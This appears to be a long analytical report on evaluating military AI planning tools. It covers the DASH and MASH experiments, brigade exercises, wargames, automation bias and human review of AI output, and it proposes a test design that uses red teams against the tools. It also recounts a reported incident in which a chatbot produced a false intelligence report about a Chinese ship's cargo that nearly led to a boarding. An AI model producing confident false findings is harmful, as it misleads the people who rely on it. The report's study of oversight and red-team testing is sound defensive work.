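The biggest problem with the comparison is that only the software had its data prepared for it. Before the experiment, the crews and the software both received about 20 pages of material, from the commander's intent to tables of missiles and jammers, but the software also had tidy tables with every figure in the same form. The crews forgot or misremembered parts of the material under pressure, and might have scored higher with the same tables. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* makes a similar point, and adds that a two-week sprint is far from a full deployment.

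Unfamiliar problems were a handicap for the software too, since no tool had long operations-centre experience either. For anyone worried about brittleness, the most encouraging part of the result is that the best tool could work from the facts in the briefing without needing prior examples of a drifting ship. But because the briefing supplied those facts, the tool never had to detect that a ship had lost power or that its own data were wrong.

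The same is true of the damaged base. Finding new bases for aircraft is replanning after a failure, which is useful to test. But the problem began with a correct report of the failure, so the test did not cover detecting or explaining it, the steps language models struggled with most when tools failed silently.

Weather caused some disruption during DASH-3. The simulation could not fully represent it, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight would be late. The military calls this white carding. It could be an easy way to test a planner, because organisers can introduce any event, including one the software cannot represent. Henley does not report how the tools' plans changed after these announcements.

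*The Machine Staff* describes a viable plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Evaluators can check a plan against these limits without considering what red would do next. By this standard, a plan to send the whole brigade over the north bridge is viable even if red is waiting to destroy the bridge halfway through the crossing.

A plan can also be viable without being good. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for further work. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). Basing the tools on a fixed set of checked documents probably helped. He also said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

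If software handled all 13 steps of the Air Force's model and got each one right 97% of the time, and if its errors were independent, the whole plan would be right only 67% of the time.

### Several tools in a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these steps in a two-week experiment called MASH, the multi-decision version of DASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a sequence of three tools. The first recommended actions blue could take against a target. The second ranked the weapons or other capabilities suited to each action. The third added the support each choice would need and turned the result into a COA. Different companies could supply the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

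Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software it could do five or six in that time. By then he had also had a week's practice, and developers sitting behind the crews had changed the tools in response to their comments. The organisers saw the volume and quality of courses of action rise in the second week. Such fast improvement is a good reason to run these events, but it also means that the final scores came from people and software that had adapted to each other and to this type of scenario.

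The airmen and Space Force personnel who used the tools also evaluated them and looked for faults in the tools' reasoning. Neither Henley nor DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) gives an error rate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analysed, and that early trends again showed faster decisions.

Error rates matter more when tools are used in a chain, because errors accumulate and the later tools' output may hide an earlier mistake. If the first tool wrongly treats jamming a radar as possible, the second will rank the jammers, the third will find them fuel and an escort, and the result will look like a careful plan. One wrong weight limit for the south bridge spoiled an otherwise sound branch in this way.

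The next DASH, in the summer of 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) includes an official photograph dated 23 July, and Edwards (2026) reported on the event in September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. While the crews were working, the organisers changed the rules of engagement, which state when forces may fire. This tests contingency handling well because the change may forbid a plan that was valid a minute earlier, and a tool that doesn't register the change will keep recommending that plan.

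Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* doesn't report how the tools responded to the new rules, or how many of their courses of action were viable. Ohlund said that the experiment had focused on game theory, and that the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. The focus on game theory could mean that the experiment included an enemy who reacts, which the earlier experiments lacked, or only that the tools calculated the enemy's best replies. A person playing the enemy would be a harder test, because that person could choose a reply that the calculation left out.

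### A brigade that kept AI out of its courses of action

The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division used AI against a live opposing force at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the results to reporters (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*). The brigade had spent a year building language models into its planning, training them on doctrine and giving each staff section its own chatbots.

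The staff used AI to analyse the mission and draft orders. When orders arrived from division, the brigade could send its units a warning order, the first notice of a coming operation, in under half an hour. It also used AI to process more than 25,000 reports over ten days.

It did not use AI to develop courses of action (COAs) because, according to Bell, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and the work needs a skilled staff. But he thought AI could help test a COA before contact with the enemy.

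Bell said that battalions normally receive their orders around the time the enemy's reconnaissance begins, but that this time they were ready 72 hours ahead. They built every obstacle in the plan, rehearsed, and then added more. The opposing force launched three chemical attacks and tried to break through with robots, but the defence held.

This is one commander's account of one exercise, with no second brigade for comparison. The defence might have held without AI, and the opposing force may have been trying to give the brigade useful practice as well as to win, as at other training centres. But the explanation is convincing, because three extra days would help against almost any failure, including one that nobody has listed. Soldiers who have rehearsed and have spare obstacles can adapt to events the plan doesn't cover. AI may have made the brigade more adaptable by saving time on paperwork,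 even though it had no part in the plan itself.

Other studies partly support Bell's view of maps and terrain. The text-only version of COA-GPT beat the older AI methods on average without human advice, but a version that also received a picture of the battlefield did no better than those methods until a person advised it. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, a study from Dakota State University, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial platform, Palantir's AIP, to develop COAs for battalions. They trained a model on manuals and other military documents and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It could produce effective plans for some scenarios, but it misread data, gave inconsistent outputs and was hard to connect to other systems. Its most notable weakness was poor handling of maps and other graphics. The researchers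 advise caution about using commercial tools for this kind of planning.

Almost all the COAs from DASH-3's best tool were viable, which seems to contradict all this, but the tasks differed. The Las Vegas tools had tables of missiles, fuel and ranges, and Henley says they took routing into account. Ordinary software has calculated routes for decades, and a program can do that part while a language model reads the instructions. Bell's staff would have needed a model to judge how hills, woods and roads shape an infantry fight, which is harder to put in a table. Newer models also read images better than GPT-4 did, so Bell's judgement is most reliable for the tools his brigade had.

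### Thunderforge and Global 21

Thunderforge, the planning system for large US headquarters, has less public evidence behind it than DASH. It includes Scale AI's agents, Anduril's Lattice software and a Microsoft language model, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command would use it in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. This looks like a suitable test because Thunderforge is meant for such staffs and the exercise includes an opponent. But the article was written before the exercise, so it shows only what the command intended. A useful report of the results would include how long the same kind of staff took with and without the software, who timed them, and whether the faster plans still worked once the enemy responded.

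The Naval War College ran a much larger wargame, Global 21, for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, reports that the game had more than 700 participants and lasted nine days of 20 hours each. People planned for both sides. A simulation called Virtual Wizard helped calculate which ships each side could find and track, and AI tools helped analysts work out what had happened. Sampson directed the game and Mroszczyk led its analysis, so they know it well but are not fully independent.

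AI therefore made none of the plans, but two of the lessons bear directly on planning tools.

Global 21 was about decisions at the level of whole fleets, but the simulation needed exact positions, courses, speeds and numbers of missiles. The organisers had a few players on each side act as "Battle Watch" officers and supply these details, within the limits of the commanders' orders. Scale AI proposes to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight. Officers couldn't make these choices in every run, so software would have to make them for both sides. The way it made them would then affect the results, even though it isn't part of the plan being tested.

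Compton and colleagues also warn that the technology can start to determine how the game is played. If the simulation accepts orders only in certain formats, someone has to translate each player's decision into one of them. A move that fits no format is likely to lose whatever made it surprising, which would be a serious fault in a tool meant for finding surprises.

To find out what went wrong, analysts fed the game's records into an Air Force system called MAGE and kept its findings separate from their own so that they could compare the two. The other lesson is that AI was good at describing events but unreliable at judging which of them mattered. Losing one ship, for example, may matter little until several turns later, when it turns out that no other ship could do the same job. A planning tool would need this kind of judgement to recognise, from thousands of reports, that its plan was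 failing.

Inconsistent records caused some of the trouble. Adjudicators variously identified ships by hull number, three-letter code or name, and a single decision might be spread over a slide, a spreadsheet and someone's notes. Compton and colleagues recommend a common identifier for every unit and a time-stamped record of each decision. They also limit their findings to the tools on their secure network, used with data this disorganized. The developers of the best tool in DASH-3 had cleaned their data beforehand, but wartime reports will probably look more like Global 21's records.

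### People against an AI opponent

The Marine Corps has arranged an online tournament, Mindgame, in which service members and others will try to beat an AI opponent from a company called Strategy Robot, according to Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*. It is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. The Corps says the opponent uses game theory to produce and adapt its own courses of action and is "not a scripted computer opponent" like the one that COA-GPT faced.

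There are two scenarios, one with a carrier strike group on each side and the other with drone swarms. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) reports that players may face the AI repeatedly and must complete at least five games in each scenario. Repeated play makes this a promising test, because a player who loses can try something odd in the next game, and players who find a weakness may tell each other. The attacks on KataGo came from this kind of search, although a program did most of the searching.

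The scoring suits a competition better than an evaluation. Each player's final score combines averages of the five best results in each scenario. The average of someone who won only five of 20 games in a scenario would look like that of a player who never lost. A fair estimate of the AI's strength requires the results of every game, in the order played. Those results would show whether people get better at beating the AI with practice, and whether it then adapts to them.

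Players can make only the moves that the simulation, Command Professional Edition, allows. The tournament could still reveal moves that the AI failed to anticipate, but it is less likely to show how the AI would handle something the simulation leaves out.

### Which kinds of failure the tests included

The table sorts the tests by the four kinds of failure. "Not reported" means the published accounts describe no such failure, though one may have occurred. In the 101st Airborne's exercise and Global 21, people made the plans, so any surprises tested those people more than the software.

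| Test | Foreseen event | Event outside the model | Opponent's move outside the model | Tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | On paper only | No | No | Yes, through officers' grades |
| COA-GPT in StarCraft II | No | No | No, red followed a script | Only through the score |
| DASH-1 and DASH-2 | Not reported | Possibly, the weather | Not reported | Yes |
| DASH-3 | Yes, such as a damaged base | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
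| MASH | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, without error rates |
| DASH, July 2026 | Yes, new rules of engagement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 101st Airborne brigade | Yes, for a human plan | Not reported | Possibly, for a human plan | Not reported |
| Dakota State study | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Thunderforge at Pacific Sentry | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
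| Global 21 | Likely, for human plans | Not reported | Likely, for human plans | Yes, in the analysis |
| Mindgame tournament (no results yet) | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Possibly |

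## Can human staff catch what the tool gets wrong?

Armed forces that use AI planning tools usually rely on people to catch the tools' mistakes. A decision support system doesn't issue orders, so a staff has to review every course of action (COA) it produces before anyone carries it out. How well this review protects against mistakes depends on what the staff knows and how much time it has.

### What a reviewer needs

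In the river crossing, a language model summarised the engineers' survey and gave the south bridge a limit of 70 tonnes instead of 40. To catch the error, an officer needs the survey itself, because nothing in the summary looks wrong. She has to know that the brigade's tanks weigh over 60 tonnes, or she won't see why the difference matters. She also needs a few minutes to check the survey before the tanks set off, and the authority to stop a plan her commander has already approved.

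A useful check therefore takes time, expertise, independent information and authority. Independent information is often the hardest of these to get. A second chatbot that checked the plan against the first one's summary would only confirm the 70-tonne figure, and checking the timetable against the tool's own map wouldn't reveal a flood.

Reviewers also need expertise in the subject the tool gets wrong. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, for instance, an officer who knew little about sensors would probably have missed the unsuitable ones.

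People are more likely than the software to spot an enemy move that it doesn't include, but even experienced staff can miss one, as the red team's surprise attack in the Millennium Challenge exercise showed.

### How long checking takes

Suppose that 97% of a tool's COAs are viable, as with the best tool in DASH-3, and that its errors are independent. The chance that a set of ten contains at least one bad COA is

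1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%

If each check takes two minutes, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, about as long as the crews in that experiment took to write their own. If the brigade learned at 21:00 that the north bridge was down, this review would leave less than ten minutes to choose a COA and issue orders before the brigade had to turn south.

The staff will carry out only one COA, so it could check just its favourite. A COA chosen at random would be bad 3% of the time, but the staff chooses the one that looks best, and a mistake can make a COA look better. For example, a plan that leaves out refuelling the tanks looks faster than one that includes it. If a bad COA always looked like the best of its set, the favourite would be bad 26% of the time. Checking only the favourite saves 18 minutes, and the staff should use some of that time to check it properly.

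These figures change if the errors have a common cause. If one fault spoils either all ten COAs or none of them, only 3% of sets contain a bad COA, but every COA in those sets is bad. A reviewer who compares the ten with one another may notice one that differs from the rest, but not a fault that they all share.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 courses of action (COAs) are bad, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones but wrongly reject 5% of the good ones. They would reject 24 bad COAs and about 48 good ones, so about two in three rejections would be mistaken. Whether the review helps depends on what replaces the rejected COAs.

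| What the staff does | Viable COAs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 970 |
| Replaces each rejected COA with another from the tool | 992 |
| Replaces each rejected COA with one of its own | 956 |

If 48% of the staff's own COAs are viable, as in DASH-3, the review does more harm than good, as the last row shows. That assumption underrates the staff, since the DASH-3 crews were working outside their specialism, and an officer who finds the wrong sensor in a plan can often just change the sensor. The middle row overrates the tool if its errors have a common cause, because the replacement may then have the same fault.

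### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, as when the brigade sends its tanks to the weak bridge. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the tool gave no warning. Events outside the model tend to cause errors of omission, because the tool can't warn of them.

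The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. One was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have helped them catch the mistake. They had also trained to react quickly and trust the system. The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery also mistook for a missile.

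The Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire but little time and little independent information. Their training made some sense, because a crew that waits to be sure about a real missile may not survive. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

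Crews can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation gives a narrower account, in which the system's data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while members of the crew reported it descending. In both accounts, crew members relied on their own mistaken judgement instead of the system's correct information.

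Horowitz and Kahn had earlier tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both tendencies, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Someone who gives up a right answer for wrong advice has trusted too much, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice has trusted too little. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrust. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most. An army that gives everyone a short course in AI could therefore increase automation bias among those who started with the least experience.

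In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues had thought the opposite was possible, because officers under pressure to decide quickly might lean on software more than civilians do.

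The result is encouraging, and it is among the little direct evidence on people with military training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI helped, but concede they can't prove it. The academy also selects its students, and fewer than half of those contacted took part. The civilians had answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI, so part of the gap may come from timing. The cadets answered a 12-minute survey with a small amount of course credit at stake, on a task with one right answer. A staff reviewing a COA has to check dozens of details without being told which ones the software got wrong.

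Better software could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A more accurate tool may therefore not lead to fewer bad plans. As an invented example, suppose a developer improves a tool from 97% viable COAs to 99%, and the staff, who now rarely find anything wrong, catch 30% of the bad ones instead of 80%. Out of 1,000 COAs, the number of bad ones that get through rises from 6 to 7. A tool that was right 99.9% of the time would be safer however careless its users became, because it would produce only one bad COA in 1,000.

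Language models may add to the problem because their explanations are so fluent. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong. It also describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gave people false confidence. Neither study was about military staffs.

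A wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 did involve officers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team with access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them defended the plan with "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. At the river, a 30-minute delay would have used all the time the brigade had before it needed to turn south.

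Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. People also become attached to the first plan they see when a person wrote it, and no team received the same flawed plan from a human colleague for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the delay was due to AI.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN in September that the military had prepared to act on the claim.

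An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Officials looked closely at the underlying intelligence only shortly before the operation was due to begin, and called the operation off.

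According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's anonymous sources described the move to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

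*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, notes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the story. In a later statement for The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and said that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The statement neither confirms nor denies the incident.

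If CNN's account is right, this was an intelligence failure that carried over into planning, and the planners may have done nothing wrong. Their plan for boarding the ship could have passed all the usual checks, such as those on fuel, timing and forces, and still have relied on a false statement about the cargo.

The analyst was the first person able to catch the error, and had the manifest information at hand. Everyone after the analyst saw a finished report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that the second use of AI put the finding into a format that decision-makers are used to trusting. An unedited chatbot answer might have made a reader suspicious, but the standard layout suggested that a trained analyst had already weighed the evidence.

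The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts with finding the mistake. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said AI had increased the pressure to produce intelligence faster. The West Point result doesn't contradict the claim about younger analysts, because it compared cadets with civilians of their own age, not older officers.

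Human review stopped the operation, so the case does not prove that review fails. Whether review would catch the next error depends on why officials looked again. A rule requiring them to check the sources before any boarding would probably catch it, but if they looked again only because one officer felt uneasy, the next error might get through. The number of false reports that nobody questioned is also unknown. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

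The analyst had let the chatbot draw the conclusion as well as search the data. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that AI can help analysts do research and query data faster but can't yet replace human analysis. He said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*).

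Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they want standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies distribute. No review can catch every error, so a more achievable rule would require analysts to mark which findings came from a chatbot. Officials preparing to board a ship would then know what to check first.

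### CSET's advice to commanders

CSET recommended five measures in 2025 for commanders who use decision support systems. Most would help more with errors in the tool than with unexpected events in battle.

Commanders should set criteria for when and where their staff may use a system, and be ready to change its settings as conditions change. The brigade's commander might allow the tool to write timetables but require every weight limit to come from the engineers' survey. That rule would have caught the 70-tonne mistake. He could also forbid staff to use the tool during a flood, but that would help only once someone had noticed the flooding.

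CSET also wants operators to have thorough training, with exams for those involved in lethal operations. Good training would teach them what a tool leaves out. Training everyone who uses these tools would be difficult, though, because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give advanced AI tools to all three million of its personnel, according to The Indian Express.

Units should go through regular certification and share performance figures with data scientists. The combined figures could reveal a common fault, like the one behind most of the bad recommendations in DASH-2, that no single staff would see often enough to recognise. But a certificate applies only to the software the unit tested, which could soon be replaced under the Pentagon's 30-day policy on new models.

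Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, who would teach others about the tools, document system flaws and user mistakes, and report problems to higher authority. In the ship case, such an officer could have told the analyst that chatbots make this kind of error. The records would help the next unit more than the one that suffers the failure. For example, once a unit has reported that its tool missed a flood, other staffs can list floods as a possibility and prepare a branch plan for them.

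| Measure | Foreseen event | Event outside the model | Opponent's move outside the model | Tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for use | Some help | Only once someone notices the change | Only once someone notices the change | Strong help for figures that people must check |
| Trained operators | Some help | Some help, if they know what the tool leaves out | Little help | Strong help |
| Regular certification | Some help | Only if the tests include such events | Only if a person plays red freely | Strong help, until the software changes |
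| Responsible AI officer | Little help | Little help | Little help | Some help |
| Records of incidents | Some help | Helps the next unit | Helps until red tries something else | Strong help for errors that recur |

The opponent's column is the weakest because all five measures concern the software and the people who run it, and the opponent can change its methods faster than a unit can write up an incident. A capable red cell and an uncommitted reserve would help more against the opponent.

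### Planning without the tool

Staff officers learn to judge plans largely by making them. If software writes the plans, junior officers get less of this practice, and some of them will later be the senior officers whose job is to catch the software's mistakes.

Armies have lost skills for reasons other than AI, as the decline in detailed planning at the US Army's Combat Training Centers showed. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says that targeting declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also says that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But a command that can't fill its targeting posts will struggle to verify it.

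Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult AI, and stop using it whenever they begin to lose track of the plan. They also want staff training to include making the models fail, so that planners see the limits for themselves. Thinking first protects against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This takes time, but a staff could compromise by sketching one COA and listing its assumptions before looking at the tool's ten.

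They go further and argue that generative AI can't reason about unprecedented situations, because it works from patterns in past data. Their main example is an exercise on a Chinese cyberattack, in which Donovan never suggested that Taiwan might be relevant. But neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the students didn't think of it either. The lead facilitator thought of it after noticing that students' proposals had stopped covering Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. The example is better evidence for having a reviewer with different knowledge than for a permanent limit on AI, especially since GPT-4o is now an old model.

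Practising without the tool would help with all four kinds of failure. A staff that can plan by hand can write its own branches, replan when a flood makes the tool's map useless, and recognise a wrong weight limit. It can also keep working if red jams the network or breaks into the software. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because of similar worries about satellite navigation. But practice won't ensure that anyone thinks of the dam, and human planners have often missed such things.

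This training also competes with other training. The 101st Airborne brigade used AI for paperwork but still wrote its own courses of action, so its staff practised the part of planning that reviewers most need to understand. Other units could divide the work the same way, at least until tools become clearly better at writing courses of action than the people checking them.

Armies could keep reviewers alert by planting errors, as airport security agencies do when they project fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens. If trainers replaced one COA in ten with a faulty one, about 13% of the COAs that staff reviewed from the 97% tool would be faulty instead of 3%, which would give staff more reason to keep looking. Trainers could also measure how many of the planted errors staff caught, instead of guessing at figures like 80%.

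## What would a test for brittleness look like, and is one required?

A test for brittleness measures how far performance drops when conditions change. Testers give a tool and its users some ordinary problems and some in which something goes wrong without warning, then compare the results. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains many parts of such a test and covers operational testing, in which real users try a system in realistic conditions. But its December 2024 version did not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning. US policy since then has favoured putting new models into use quickly.

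### What a good average hides

A short test record proves as little as a short record of past wars. If a tool passes 20 problems out of 20, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The tool would have to pass about 300 in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and a single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. When there are no failures, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of problems, a shortcut called the rule of three.

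Collecting more answers to the same problems hardly helps. The 6,000 solutions that each of two companies generated in DASH-2, for instance, covered only about 20 problems. The number of separate problems that such a set is worth is

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

where *N* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number of answers to each problem, and ρ (rho) measures how far the answers to one problem succeed or fail together. If they always do, ρ is 1 and the 6,000 solutions are worth 20 problems. If ρ is 0.5 they are worth 40, and even at 0.1 they are worth only 194.

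The limit also applies only to problems like those in the test, so 300 dry nights are no evidence about floods.

The average is even less useful when the tool faces an enemy. A tool that handled 32 of 33 equally common kinds of situation perfectly, and always failed in the other one, would average 97%, the same as the best score in DASH-3. That situation would come up by chance about 3% of the time, but an enemy who discovered it could produce it every time. Testers therefore need to know the tool's worst result and how hard it was to find, as well as its average.

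### A stronger design

A better test would have six steps, which the river crossing can illustrate.

1. Vary the inputs. Testers change the river level, the weather, the hour of arrival and the place where red waits. With three settings for each there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen crossings include every pair of settings at least once. This is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Department of Defense manual. The nine crossings would include any fault that needs fog and a late arrival together, but could miss one that needs three conditions at once. Testers should also reword the briefing, since rewording alone has changed language models' advice.
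2. Withhold or corrupt data. In one crossing the engineers' survey is missing, and in another the summary says 70 tonnes instead of 40. A good tool would ask for the survey or point out the mismatch. Other crossings need correct data, or a tool that objected to everything would get full marks.
3. Insert unannounced events while the staff is carrying out the plan. The people who choose the events work apart from the developers, as in SAIL-ON. In some crossings nothing happens, so that testers can count false alarms. Testers also shouldn't name the event, because an announcement that the river has flooded does the detecting and explaining for the staff.
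4. Let a human red team study the tool and adapt. Officers playing red get several weeks with the tool, then fight it repeatedly and keep whatever works. When the developers have fixed a weakness, red tries again.
5. Compare a staff with the tool, a staff alone and the tool alone. All three get the same data in the same form. Testers assign the staffs at random, and half of them use the tool first, so that practice doesn't favour either method.
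6. Measure more than viability. Time to notice runs from the first sign of trouble until someone, or the software, reports that the plan is failing. Time to recover runs from then until the units have workable new orders. Testers also record the worst outcome. Runs in which nobody notices must stay in the results, or a tool that missed every difficult case would appear to be the quickest.

How much the red team should know about the tool is debatable. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, found that published attacks on AI mostly assume free access to the model, which an enemy would be unlikely to have once the usual protections were in place. A test in which the red team has its own copy is therefore harsher than what the tool would probably face. But some planning tools run on commercial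 models, and an enemy may be able to buy access to the same model or a closely related one. Testers could use two red teams, one with a copy and one that sees only blue's actions.

### One night at the river

In one run, the dam fails at 21:10, ten minutes after the brigade starts crossing the north bridge. At first the staff sees only that the crossing rate has fallen from 200 vehicles an hour to 80. At 21:40 a drone sends a picture of water on the approach road. The staff stops the column at 21:45, with 80 vehicles on the far bank, and has new orders with every unit by 22:15. It has taken 35 minutes to notice the failure and 30 to recover. If the staff had taken another hour to notice, 160 vehicles would have been on the far bank.

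After many such nights, the testers might have results like these, which are invented:

| Share of nights with a good outcome | Staff alone | Tool alone | Staff with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nights | 80% | 96% | 95% |
| Nights with an unannounced event | 60% | 20% | 40% |

This tool is very brittle. Staff compensate for some of its failures, but they handle surprises worse than they would without it, perhaps because they wait for a warning that the software can't give.

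The commander might still want the tool. If surprises happen by chance on one night in ten, a staff with the tool succeeds on 89.5% of nights and a staff alone on 78%. On average, the tool is worth using unless surprises happen on more than 43% of nights. But if red can cause the surprise whenever it likes, the staff should plan without the tool, because on surprise nights it succeeds 40% of the time with the tool and 60% without it. If a test had reported only viability on ordinary nights, the commander would not have known about this choice.

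A test of this kind is feasible. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 75%, testers need about 50 ordinary nights and 50 nights with an event. Detecting a drop to 85% would take about 140 of each. With 50 nights for each of the six figures in the table, the test has 300 crossings, 200 of which need a staff. If each of those 200 lasts two hours and ten staffs work at once, they take 40 hours. In practice, the test would need somewhat more crossings, because results from the same staff aren't independent and staffs learn to expect trouble.

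Writing the events would probably take longer than running them. Fifty floods would be almost the same problem repeated 50 times, so the testers need events of many different kinds. Even then, somebody on the test team will have thought of each event, so a good result would show that the tool and its users can cope with events they did not expect, but not with every such event. The red team partly makes up for this, because its members can invent moves that the test's designers never considered.

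### What existing guidance covers

In 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force tested AI by "ad hoc and bespoke" methods and had no standard, repeatable process. They recommended a permanent red team for AI, followed by tests against the threats it uncovered. They also found that defences designed against known attacks don't work against new ones. KataGo's developers ran into the same problem. The National Academies also found that making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, by an amount that nobody yet understands well. A test should report both robustness and ordinary performance, because a developer could improve one at the expense of the other.

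The Department of Defense had no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI when the National Academies wrote their report, but its December 2024 manual filled much of that gap. The manual requires test data that the developers never see. These data must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must judge whether users can predict what a system will do, even outside its expected range, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Testers must also help monitor the system once it is in use and provide ways to revert to an earlier version.

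These rules would catch many errors in a planning tool, but they did not cover most of the newest tools. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program, such as one that recognises tanks in photographs, learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until testing procedures for them "mature". That rules out both language models that draft COAs and red agents trained in a simulator. The exclusion made some sense, because a rule that nobody knows how to follow produces paperwork and little testing. But it left the least predictable tools without the procedures that applied to better-understood ones.

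According to the manual, testers should also build their hidden data from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. This keeps the tests realistic, but existing scenarios may contain few surprises.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during a system's development. It describes its contents as guidance, so it does not bind programme managers. The department's companion *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators, which decision support systems aren't meant to do.

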